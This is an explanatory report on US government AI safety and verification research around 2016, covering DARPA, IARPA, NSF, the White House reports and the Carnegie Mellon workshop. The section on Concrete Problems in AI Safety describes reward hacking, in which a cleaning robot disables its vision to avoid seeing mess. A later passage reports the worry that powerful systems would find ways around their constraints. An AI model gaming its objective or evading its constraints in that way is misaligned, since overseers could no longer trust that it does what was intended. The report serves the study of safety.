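# US government research on AI safety and control around 2016: the DARPA, IARPA and NSF programmes

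## What did it mean in 2016 to make AI safe and controllable?

In 2016, making an AI system safe and controllable mostly meant having good evidence, in advance, about what it would do. Typical examples of such systems were driverless cars, drones and programs that help doctors make diagnoses. DARPA, IARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), US government agencies that fund research by others, were funding, or about to fund, work on how to tell whether an AI system will behave as its builders intend. In October 2016 the White House published two reports that put AI safety among the government's research priorities. In one of them, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government, wanted assurance that a system would operate "in a controlled, well-defined,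 and well-understood manner" before it came into wide use.

### Three ways of buying research

President Eisenhower founded DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, in 1958, after the Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised the country. Its job is to prevent such surprises and to create its own. In April 2016 its director told a Senate subcommittee that the agency makes early investments in breakthrough technologies for national security, and that Congress had given it $2.868 billion for the year (Prabhakar (2016), written statement in *Strategy and Implementation of the Department of Defense's Technology Offsets Initiative*). That autumn DARPA had about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 programme managers who together oversaw about 250 programmes.

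Programme managers propose and run DARPA's research. DARPA (2016) explained in *Innovation at DARPA* that managers usually stay four or five years, and that their identity badges show the date on which they must leave. A manager arrives with an idea and persuades the agency's leadership to back it. Companies and universities, which DARPA calls "performers", then do the work under contract, against milestones the manager set at the start. Programmes average three to five years, but DARPA will stop one early. At the end of 2015 it dropped a low-cost satellite launcher, largely because the fuel turned out to be dangerously volatile. Even if the agency's leaders want a programme on some subject, it won't happen unless a manager wants to run it. The amount of safety research DARPA bought therefore depended a good deal on which managers it had hired.

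IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, does a similar job for the intelligence agencies. It also has rotating managers and programmes of three to five years, and it has no researchers of its own. It stands out for the amount of testing it does. Jason Matheny, its director from 2015, said in early 2017 that a quarter of the budget went on test and evaluation and that IARPA reviewed its contracts every six months to decide whether to keep funding them, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review*. About 70% of its research ended up in use at other agencies, but Matheny wanted 50%, because he took a higher figure as a sign that the problems were too easy.

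Many IARPA programmes are tournaments in which several teams work on the same problem and independent testers score them. Matheny explained how the forecasting tournaments began at a Harvard forum transcribed in the Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. People kept bringing slides to show that their models, applied retrospectively, could have predicted the attacks of 11 September 2001. IARPA responded by making teams forecast events that had not happened yet. Tournaments are a good way to find out who is right if someone can define a right answer, so they would work poorly for a safety property that nobody can measure.

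NSF is the least directive of the three. Congress set it up in 1950 to support basic research, and most of its money goes to universities. It can name a topic in a solicitation (a public call for proposals), but the ideas come from the applicants. Other scientists judge them on intellectual merit and broader impacts. The National Science Foundation (2017) counted 49,285 full proposals and 11,877 awards in the 2016 fiscal year, a success rate of 24%. Outside reviewers read about 95% of the proposals. Most of the rest were special cases, such as small workshops and early-stage grants for exploratory ideas.

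### AI as it stood in 2016

The excitement in 2016 centred on deep learning. A deep neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps containing thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Programmers train it instead of writing rules into it. In the most common form of training, a computer gives the network many examples with the right answers attached and adjusts the numbers until the network's answers match. The other White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the best system's error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, against about 5% for people. In March 2016 Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one.

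AlphaGo could only play Go. The National Science and Technology Council judged that the field had made nearly all its progress in "narrow AI", systems for one specialised task, and little in "general AI", which would work well across many kinds of thinking. No system available then resembled the all-purpose chat assistants of later years.

Two features of these networks worried people who wanted to use them to control machinery. The first was opacity. An engineer can print out every number in a network and still have no idea why it classified one photograph as a dog and another as a wolf. That is a serious defect for a doctor who has to justify a treatment.

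The other was the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model misjudges it. If f is the network and x is a picture it classifies correctly, an attacker looks for a small change r, perhaps too small for a person to notice, such that f(x + r) differs from f(x). By the time Matheny spoke at Harvard, even computer science undergraduates could make a good image classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. The attack also works with physical objects, and the Council mentioned prosthetics that fool facial recognition.

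Adversarial examples matter even where there is no attacker, because they show how little an engineer can learn from an error rate. The error rate is the fraction of a test set that a network gets wrong, so it measures average performance on pictures that somebody happened to collect. A network can have a very low error rate and still fail on pictures almost identical to ones it gets right. Such rare failures matter much more in a system that controls brakes than in one that sorts holiday photographs.

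### Verification, validation and proof

Engineers already had terms for this sort of problem from their work on aircraft and power plants. *Verification* establishes that a system meets its formal specification, and *validation* that it meets its users' operational needs. A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, a car that always stops five metres short of any object may meet its specification but be useless if it makes an emergency stop for every drifting plastic bag. *Assurance* is the evidence, from tests, proofs and experience in service, that justifies confidence in a system's safety. An *assurance case*, or safety case, is a structured argument, based on this evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use.

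The strongest kind of evidence comes from *formal methods*, mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving things about it. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017), first published in July 2016 for a Carnegie Mellon workshop on safety and control, describes the three inputs a verifier needs: a model of the system S, a model of its environment E, and a property Φ that the system should have. The verifier returns yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which Φ fails. Chip designers use such tools routinely, but most of the difficulty in applying them to AI comes from having to express all three inputs mathematically.

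### A braking controller that one can prove safe

Take a car following another in a single lane. The specification Φ is that the gap to the car ahead never reaches zero.

Call the gap d, the follower's speed v and the leader's speed u. Suppose the leader can brake at a rate of at most B, and the follower can always manage at least b, which may be weaker. A car that brakes at rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. So if the leader slams on the brakes and the follower responds at once, they will not touch as long as d is positive and

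d > v²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

A real controller does not respond at once. It runs every ε seconds, and in between the follower may be accelerating at up to A. In that time it covers up to vε + Aε²/2 and picks up speed, which lengthens the stop to come. Allowing for both effects gives the controller its rule. It may accelerate only if

d > v²/(2b) − u²/(2B) + (1 + A/b)(vε + Aε²/2),

and otherwise it must brake. To put in some illustrative numbers, let both cars do 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with b = 6, B = 8 and A = 2 metres per second squared, and let the controller run ten times a second. The follower may then accelerate only if the gap is more than about 22.8 metres.

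The proof shows that the first inequality, once true, stays true. Each car has a stopping point, where it would come to rest if it braked now. The leader's stopping point never moves back. The follower's does not move forward while the car brakes, and while the car accelerates it moves forward by no more than the last term in the rule, which the controller has already allowed for. The follower's stopping point is therefore still behind the leader's each time the controller runs, so the cars never touch.

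The argument covers every combination of speeds and gaps that satisfies the inequality, and everything the leader might do within its braking limit. Test drives cannot cover all of these cases. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes a cruise-control model of this form, written for KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. According to *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012), researchers had already used KeYmaera to verify highway lane controllers, collision-avoidance manoeuvres for aircraft and the cooperation protocols of the European Train Control System.

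The proof's guarantee holds only when its assumptions are true. *Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications* (2016) contains a theorem of this kind that requires known values for the follower's maximum acceleration, for the strongest and weakest braking, and for the longest delay in the radio link between the cars. On ice, b falls and the theorem no longer applies. From some starting positions, no controller can keep the car safe, and *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) has to exclude them. An engineer can write these assumptions down and often measure them. The argument above also assumed, less obviously, that the controller knows d.

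### The same controller with a camera

When a camera and a trained network supply the distance, the controller has an estimate of d, and the proof holds only if that estimate is good enough.

The proof would still hold if the network's distance estimate were never wrong by more than e metres, because the controller could subtract e from every reading. Establishing e means proving roughly that, for every image the camera could take of a car d metres ahead, the network's output is within e of d. Checking the output against d is arithmetic, but nobody knows how to define that set of images formally.

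It is hard to define formally which images show a car. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) used a similar example, an emergency brake with a camera and a rule that the distance to an obstacle must always exceed five metres. They pointed out that a colour camera with 1000 × 600 pixels can produce 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different images. Nearly all of these are meaningless noise, and a tiny fraction show a car ahead, perhaps at dusk, in rain or half hidden behind a lorry. No formula picks out that fraction, and an engineer who had one would hardly need to train a network. Without such a formula, a theorem prover cannot use "sees the car correctly" as a specification, even though a person would understand it.

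If the network misses the car altogether, its output indicates an open road. The controller then accelerates, as its rule allows, and the cars collide even though the theorem about the controller is still true.

Other researchers had the same problem. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit for testing AI-based systems, says that writing a formal specification for perception is "extremely difficult, if not impossible". In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied a network that Audi had built to steer by camera. They also found it hard to express the relevant inputs as mathematical constraints, and noted that scale was a further problem because such a network can have millions of neurons.

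One partial workaround is to prove something weaker about the network, for instance that no change below a certain size will alter its answer on a given photograph. This is a proper specification, and it directly addresses adversarial examples. But it covers only photographs somebody already has and small changes to them, and it doesn't establish whether a wrong answer would cause a crash.

Seshia and colleagues advised specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of the network, since a requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from any object" is easy to state and makes no mention of machine learning. Dreossi and colleagues turned this into a procedure. They first analyse the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. In situations where the car is safe with the first and unsafe with the second, safety depends on the network's answer.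 They search only these situations for pictures the real network gets wrong, which makes an otherwise impossible search manageable. They then run each mistake through the full simulation to see whether it makes the car violate the requirement.

It searches for failures, though, and finding none does not prove a system correct. Dreossi and colleagues acknowledged that one cannot expect to prove the correctness of such systems. The difficulty remained in April 2025, when *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* still described network verification as workable only for networks of modest size, and realistic sensors as hard to model.

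## What did the White House ask the agencies to work on?

In October 2016 the White House asked the research agencies to fund work on explaining what AI systems do, making them trustworthy, verifying and validating them, protecting them from attack, and keeping them safe in the long term. The request came with no funding, and each agency could choose its own projects. The list followed five months of workshops, public comments and drafting, and some of the officials who would run the research helped write it.

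### The workshops

On 3 May 2016 Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer, announced four public workshops on AI and a new subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which would follow progress in AI and help coordinate the government's work on it. Felten's announcement, which appears in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), said that AI systems "can also behave in surprising ways" and that people were increasingly relying on them to advise on decisions and run machinery. The subcommittee included NSF, the Defense Department, which is DARPA's parent body, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which is IARPA's.

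The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-hosted the workshop on safety and control on 28 June at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The other workshops dealt with law, public good and economic effects. William Scherlis, the computer scientist who organised the safety workshop, said in Spice's *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (2016) that the timing was good because engineers were only beginning to settle how to build AI systems and could still make safety part of ordinary practice. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave the example of a self-driving car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night.

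Carnegie Mellon University held a technical workshop the day before. Its *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists the speakers for both days, including officials from DARPA, IARPA and NSF. One attendee also published notes on the talks and acknowledged that they were selective. The notes emphasise material relevant to controlling very advanced AI, a worry most people there did not share, and omit much of the routine engineering that filled the programme.

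### Testing, proof and the things nobody thought of

According to the notes, many attendees wanted to prevent accidents partly because an accident would frighten the public and cut off research funding. Speaking about the next one or two years, Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, said that AI could save many lives but that public fear after an accident could freeze its development.

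Moore described two ways to check a system, random testing and theorem proving, and said that people attempting a proof often discover unsafe cases. He favoured testing for the opaque systems of 2016. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the Council reported his method of writing a long list of bad outcomes and building specialised tests to look for each. The report gave the example of a photo-captioning program that had labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla". The program had passed its tests because it captioned a high percentage of all photographs correctly. Tests aimed at human faces might have caught the error.

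But somebody has to think of the bad outcome first, and showing that failures are rare takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million runs, an engineer needs about three million runs without a failure, all of them typical of real use. After any retraining, the engineer may have to start again.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), focused on what such a list leaves out. They had already written together about AI's risks in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015). Dietterich distinguished errors within a system's model of the world from events that the model omits. For instance, a car's software might allow for a pedestrian standing a metre from where the sensors indicate but have no category for someone lying in the road. Both speakers suggested running several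 models side by side and looking at any problem that shows up in one of them. Dietterich also wanted systems to hold several definitions of the same thing, so that a mistake in one would matter less.

How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each miss one pedestrian in a thousand. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same person only once in a million cases. If engineers trained both on the same photographs, they may well miss the same people, in which case the second model adds little.

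Other speakers described the difficulty of defining the requirements. Mike Wagner of Carnegie Mellon showed a slide with the rule that a car shall stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk, with brackets around "stop", "pedestrians" and "in a crosswalk". An engineer has to define each of these terms before anyone can test the car against the rule. Moore gave the example of a car that can slightly improve its driver's chance of survival by hitting a deer, which requires a programmer to enter a constant for how many deer a person is worth.

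### Launchbury's ranking

John Launchbury ran DARPA's Information Innovation Office and worked with its managers on new programmes, so his opinion of what AI lacked mattered for what DARPA would fund. He had also founded Galois, a company that applied formal methods to software. At Carnegie Mellon, he ranked the abilities of AI systems from easiest to hardest as describing, predicting and explaining.

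The ranking roughly matches the "three waves" of AI that Launchbury had been presenting since 2015 and that DARPA's director also used (Prabhakar, in *Powerful But Limited*). Launchbury described the waves at length in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In the first wave, experts write their knowledge as rules, as they do for tax software. Such programs reason well about facts but perceive the world badly and cannot learn. When DARPA held a 150-mile desert race for driverless cars in 2004, none got further than eight miles, partly because their vision software could not tell a shadow from a rock. Five cars finished a year later, which Launchbury credited to machine learning.

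Machine learning belongs to the second wave, statistical learning. One can treat a photograph as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Photographs of one face form a clump in that space, tangled with the clumps for other faces, and the layers of a neural network stretch and squash the space until the clumps separate. Launchbury called the results "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". His illustrations included an adversarial example, a picture of a panda that a network identified as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

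A third-wave system would build a model of how its data came about. A neural network needs 50,000 or more examples to read handwritten digits well, but a program that models how a hand moves to form each digit can manage with one or two. Third-wave systems should also be easier to question. A second-wave system can explain why it labelled a picture a cat only by reporting that "cat" scored the highest probability, whereas Launchbury wanted an answer that mentioned ears, paws and fur.

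Launchbury said at Carnegie Mellon that explaining would require transparent decision-making and probabilistic programming. In the latter, a person writes the model as a program that makes random choices, and the computer works backwards from the data to the choices that probably produced it. An engineer can then inspect the model. Launchbury added that verification still relied heavily on old-fashioned describing. A theorem prover such as KeYmaera, for example, applies rules that people wrote.

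None of this solves the problem of specifying perception. A year later, in the abstract for a talk to verification specialists, *Keynote Presentation*, Launchbury (2017) asked how anyone could verify face recognition when it was unclear even how to state that it was correct.

Launchbury also underrated the second wave. In 2017 he wrote that its systems had minimal ability to reason, but later language models, which are also built by statistical learning, do reason. He returned to the three waves to make sense of these models, according to Galois' *The Trajectory of AI* (2023).

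Someone in the Carnegie Mellon audience asked whether countries racing to develop AI should go "slow and secure" or "fast and risky". Launchbury answered "fast and secure". He then recalled that secure designs for the internet had once existed, but that the open and flexible design took off instead. I think that history supports the questioner's worry.

### Five things that can go wrong with a cleaning robot

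Dario Amodei of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, spent most of his talk on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper he had just written with five co-authors. They wanted to move the discussion of accidents away from extreme scenarios and towards problems that researchers could experiment on straight away. They defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design.

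"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Many of its examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to collect more of it. The program's objective is the formula for the reward, which the designer writes.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Source of the trouble |
|---|---|---|
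| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that way is faster | The objective omits things people care about |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision, having learned that seeing no mess earns a reward | The objective has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone because it cannot keep asking whose it is | People cannot afford to check the true objective often |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop | Learning by trial includes disastrous trials |
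| Distributional shift | Use its office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | The training environment differs from the real one |

Formal verification does not protect against side effects or reward hacking, because in both cases the specification itself is wrong. Engineers call this a failure of validation rather than verification. For example, a robot whose specification is to "see no mess" can satisfy it by disabling its vision, and a theorem prover would confirm that the specification was met.

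The objective is surprisingly hard to repair. There are too many kinds of vase for a designer to add a penalty for each. The obvious general remedy is to penalise change by subtracting from the reward d(s, s₀), the distance between the room's present state, s, and its starting state, s₀. But as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, the robot would then resist every change, including those that people make. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, though doing nothing is not always safe, for example when the robot is holding up a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer measures distance, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

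"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalising a robot's influence over its surroundings, using an information-theory measure called empowerment. This is how much the robot's choice of actions can determine what happens next, measured in bits. A button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit, because it can only be pressed or left alone. The penalty might also lead a robot to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. The paper presented these ideas as preliminary.

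The Council soon reprinted all five problems in its October White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, and suggested that one could describe the overall difficulty as how to give intelligent machines common sense.

### What the public comments asked for

On 27 June, the day of the technical workshop, the government also asked for written comments. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed eleven topics, the third of which was safety and control, and set a deadline of 22 July and a limit of 2,000 words. Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses on 6 September.

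MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects extracts from the White House submissions that dealt with safety. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI. X, the laboratory formerly called Google X, endorsed the five problems in Amodei's paper. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public money for research on systems that learn what their users want. The US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding, and that people's misuse of AI deserved scrutiny instead.

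The AAAI called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and for funding to support it. It argued that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, so AI researchers could learn from existing safety engineering. But it saw a particular danger in the speed and scale of automated decisions, and suggested that government consider limiting both in some settings so that people could keep up.

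Andrew Critch of MIRI used computer security as his model instead. He expected powerful systems to find ways around their constraints that would look clever or creative to a person, so designers would have to look for those ways first. Security teams commonly spend much of their research time trying to break into their own systems, and Critch thought machine-learning researchers did too little of this. The disagreement affects what research an agency should fund. A program that optimises a reward searches for gaps in its specification even if nobody is attacking it, and reward hacking occurs when it finds one. A bridge does not search for such gaps, so engineers can learn a good deal about it from loads and materials.

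### Safety engineering and Recommendation 19

The AAAI's phrase appeared in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published on 12 October. The Council said there that practitioners should not deploy a system unless they have justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. It thought the main challenge was to move a system safely from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" full of things its designers had not anticipated.

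The Council hoped that AI would mature as other engineering fields had. Such fields typically start as a craft that talented amateurs practise by intuition, then pass through a commercial stage in which skilled practitioners use rules of thumb, and end up with established theory and trained professionals. The Council thought that fast-moving areas of machine learning were still as much art as science. Recommendation 19 therefore asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work together towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering".

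Recommendation 19 was weaker than the AAAI's request for research funding. It assigned the work to the professions and mentioned no agency or budget. A separate recommendation was that the government prioritise basic and long-term AI research, but it did not single out safety.

Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh made a similar complaint about the whole document in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017). He recommended it as comprehensive and balanced but found that it left several of the hardest issues, including autonomous weapons and the effect on jobs, to others. His sharpest criticism was about explanations, which doctors need because they take professional responsibility for their decisions. The Council had admitted that explanations were hard to extract from machine learning, but Bundy noted that it did not discuss what to do about this "crucial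 drawback".

That is a fair criticism of the report, but the Council did take explanation up in the research plan that it released alongside.

### Strategy 4

The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* has seven strategies. The fourth is about safety and security. In it, the National Science and Technology Council named four sources of danger, citing a Defense Department presentation from March 2015.

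- *Complex and uncertain environments.* A system may face more situations than anyone can test, including some that its designers never considered.
- *Emergent behaviour.* A system that goes on learning after release may come to behave in ways that are hard to predict. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, another of Launchbury's examples, learned to be offensive from Twitter users within a day.
- *Goal misspecification.* The goal in the program may differ from the one the programmer had in mind, as with the cleaning robot.
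- *Human-machine interaction.* People respond to a system in different ways, and their responses affect its safety. A self-driving car that hands over control in a construction zone is only as safe as the driver who takes it.

The first research topic was explanation. The Council observed that some techniques have built-in explanations. A decision tree, for instance, is a series of questions that a program learns from data, and a doctor can follow the path from the patient's symptoms to the diagnosis. However, decision trees are generally less accurate than deep networks. The Council wanted researchers to develop systems that could explain their own results but did not say how, so the plan only partly answers Bundy.

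On trust, it listed the qualities of complex systems that people already rely on, such as the manual controls of a car. Users can see how these systems work and accept their outputs. The systems can be evaluated, they do what the user intends, and the user can take back control. It also wanted operators to be trained well enough to know a system's limits.

For verification and validation, the Council asked for new methods, including systems that could detect, diagnose and repair their own faults. It cited a program from NASA's Ames Research Center that detects anomalies in data and had monitored the space shuttle and the International Space Station. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing a version in a military transport plane, where it helped predict valve failures, and almost immediately recovered ten times that amount through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. This is good evidence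 that monitoring works on machinery, but weaker evidence that it would work on a self-driving car's judgement, because conditions on a normal street vary more than the readings from a healthy valve.

On security, the Council was interested in attackers who contaminate a system's training data, tamper with its algorithms or disguise objects. In a final paragraph, it asked for research on long-term safety and value alignment, which means making a system's goals match what people intend.

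### Priorities without a budget

Strategy 4 does not rank these topics, set milestones or specify sums of money. Only Congress could appropriate funds, and according to its covering letter, the plan did not define research agendas for individual agencies. Each agency would follow its own mission, legal authority and budget, while coordinating with the others to keep the government's overall research consistent with the plan. Most of this coordination had yet to begin. The Council noted that the government's computing-research programme had no working group specifically for AI, and recommended developing a framework for carrying out the plan.

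The plan could still give agencies a common list to check their research against for gaps. The Council wanted federal money to go where industry was unlikely to invest, and it isn't obvious that safety research qualifies. Experts at the workshops had said that doubts about safety were one of the main obstacles to using AI, which gives companies a strong reason to pay for the research themselves. The case for public funding is stronger for methods that any company could use once they were published, since no single company would capture the benefit.

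It is also hard to tell how much the plan shaped the agencies' priorities and how much it reflected priorities they already had. The Council's subcommittee commissioned it on 15 June, less than two weeks before the Carnegie Mellon workshop. Lynne Parker of NSF co-chaired the task force with IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, who spoke at the workshop about verification, validation, security and control. Launchbury represented DARPA, and the plan's account of the history of AI uses his three waves. When one of these agencies later funded a topic from Strategy 4, its officials may have wanted to do so before they put the topic in the plan.

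The White House published the plan three months before President Obama left office, and the next administration could change it. In September 2018, NITRD published its *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research*, which asked the public whether the government should revise the plan and which aims to add, change or remove.

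## Why did the Pentagon want autonomous systems that could be verified?

The Pentagon wanted to use more autonomous machines, but its advisers had concluded that commanders would not use machines they did not trust, and testing alone could not establish that trust. It would take centuries of test drives to show that a driverless car is slightly safer than a human driver, and military machines also face enemies who try to make them fail. Mathematical proof offered another kind of evidence. By 2016 DARPA had shown that verified software could protect a full-sized helicopter from hackers, though that software did not learn.

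One of these systems was a 130-foot ship that DARPA had built to follow submarines for months without a crew. Prabhakar told the Senate subcommittee in April 2016 that the ship would comply with international rules for avoiding collisions and cost a fraction of what crewed ships cost. A navy can get those savings only if it lets the ship make its own decisions and an officer is willing to send it out.

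### The Defense Science Board's study

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, completed a study of autonomy in June 2016. The study became public in late August, according to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016). The Defense Science Board (2016) wanted the military to adopt autonomy faster, partly because adversaries could buy much of the same technology. It saw a lack of trust as the main obstacle, and expected that without trust the military would use autonomous systems only for missions that were impossible without them. It also warned that too much trust leads people to use a machine for jobs it cannot do.

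Commercial experience with autonomous systems was only a limited guide for the Pentagon. A company can arrange its warehouse to suit the robots and leave the hard cases to people, but an army has to operate in whatever terrain it encounters. Few companies face an opponent trying to defeat their machines, as an army does. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, feed it false GPS signals, or stage misleading situations to corrupt what a system learns from experience.

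The board thought that people working with a machine should be able to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next, intervene, and afterwards find out why it acted as it did. It traced many airliner accidents of the 1990s to crews and flight computers with different goals. For example, the crew might be trying to stay on the approach to the runway while the computer was trying to abort the landing. The ability to take over is also a limited safeguard, because people who have been busy with something else are bad at suddenly having to diagnose a complicated problem.

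The board called the Pentagon's test methods inadequate for software that learns. Those methods strictly separated testing during development from testing by the eventual users, but a system that learns keeps changing after both. The board proposed testing throughout a system's life. Engineers would run thousands of random but realistic scenarios in simulation, then try the extreme cases in the real world to check the simulation's accuracy. The board suggested starting with logistics software, because experts can easily score its plans. It also proposed giving robots an on-board simulator that would test each command before the robot carried it out and block any that broke a set of rules.

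All of this depends on an accurate simulator, and the board noted that some programmes did not update their models when the design changed. A simulator also contains only the hazards that somebody put into it, a concern Dietterich raised at Carnegie Mellon.

A 2012 Pentagon directive required extensive verification and testing before anyone fielded an autonomous weapon, but the department did not know how to produce that evidence for the most capable systems. The Defense Science Board asked for new ways to test autonomy in a report that same year. By March 2015 the department's working group on autonomy had made testing and verification one of its research areas (Autonomy COI, 2015). In May 2015 a Pentagon strategy paper called testing every state and every input "an unachievable goal". Sandeep Neema of DARPA quoted it in *Assured Autonomy* (2017), when presenting the agency's later programme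 on machines that learn.

### 275 million miles, or 11 billion

The best-known estimate of how much testing would be needed is for cars. It comes from *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock that the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, published in April 2016. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe.

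Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, so the human benchmark is F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A car with this failure rate gets through n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that a car's true rate is below F, n must be large enough that a car with rate F would get through only 5% of the time:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving 24 hours a day at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year and would need about 12.5 years. Google's 55 cars drove 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

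This distance is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would be involved in about three deaths over that distance and would pass only one time in twenty. A car would have to be about 13 times safer than a person to have an 80% chance of passing. A tester who expects a smaller improvement has to drive further and count the deaths.

The 11 billion miles come from a test of this second kind. Kalra and Paddock supposed that the car really is 20% safer than a human driver, so that its death rate λ is 0.872 per 100 million miles against the human rate H of 1.09. The tester accepts a 5% risk of declaring a car safer when it is not, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The distance required is

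n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))² ≈ 11.3 billion miles,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The same 100 cars would need 518 years. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, small improvements are extremely expensive to demonstrate. A car that is 5% safer would need 215 billion miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
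|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

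Neema opened his case for a new approach with "11B miles, 500 years, $6B". The miles and years come from the most demanding entry in Kalra and Paddock's table. The cost, which works out at about 55 cents a mile, is not from their calculation. The 500 years depend on the size of the fleet, and with 10,000 cars the test would take about five years. Americans drive 11 billion miles in roughly a day and a half, so the evidence would build up quickly once the cars were on sale, but a regulator wants it before then.

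RAND had shown only that road tests were not enough. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* made this point because some readers had concluded that nobody could ever test a driverless car. Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies, though they expected some uncertainty to remain. Their figures are optimistic because they treat the human death rate as fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

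Weapons get far fewer trials than cars. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research worked on a long-range anti-ship missile that would depend less on outside surveillance to find its target. Prabhakar reported that its first two flight tests, in 2013, met all their objectives. Under RAND's first formula, two successes in two tests give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than 78%. Engineers could also use physics and tests of the missile's parts, but they had much less evidence of that kind for software that learns.

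### Hacking a helicopter

A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, however rare. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS, investigated whether anyone could prove useful things about software as large as an aircraft's. The computer scientist Kathleen Fisher started it, and Launchbury was one of its later managers. HACMS addressed hacking rather than AI, but it was the most thorough trial of formal methods on autonomous vehicles at the time.

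Many break-ins exploit ordinary programming errors. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) described how researchers had taken over a car in 2011 with a doctored song. The song played normally on a PC, but the car's CD player copied more data than it had reserved memory for. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, which let the researchers run their own code. They could then reach the brakes, because the car's computers were all connected. A language or a proof that guarantees *memory safety* rules out this class of error.

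HACMS ran for four and a half years, in three phases. One team worked on aircraft, in a project that Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* valued at $18 million. The team included Boeing, Rockwell Collins, the University of Minnesota, Launchbury's old company Galois and the Australian research institute NICTA. It developed its methods on a small quadcopter that all the researchers could examine. Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot.

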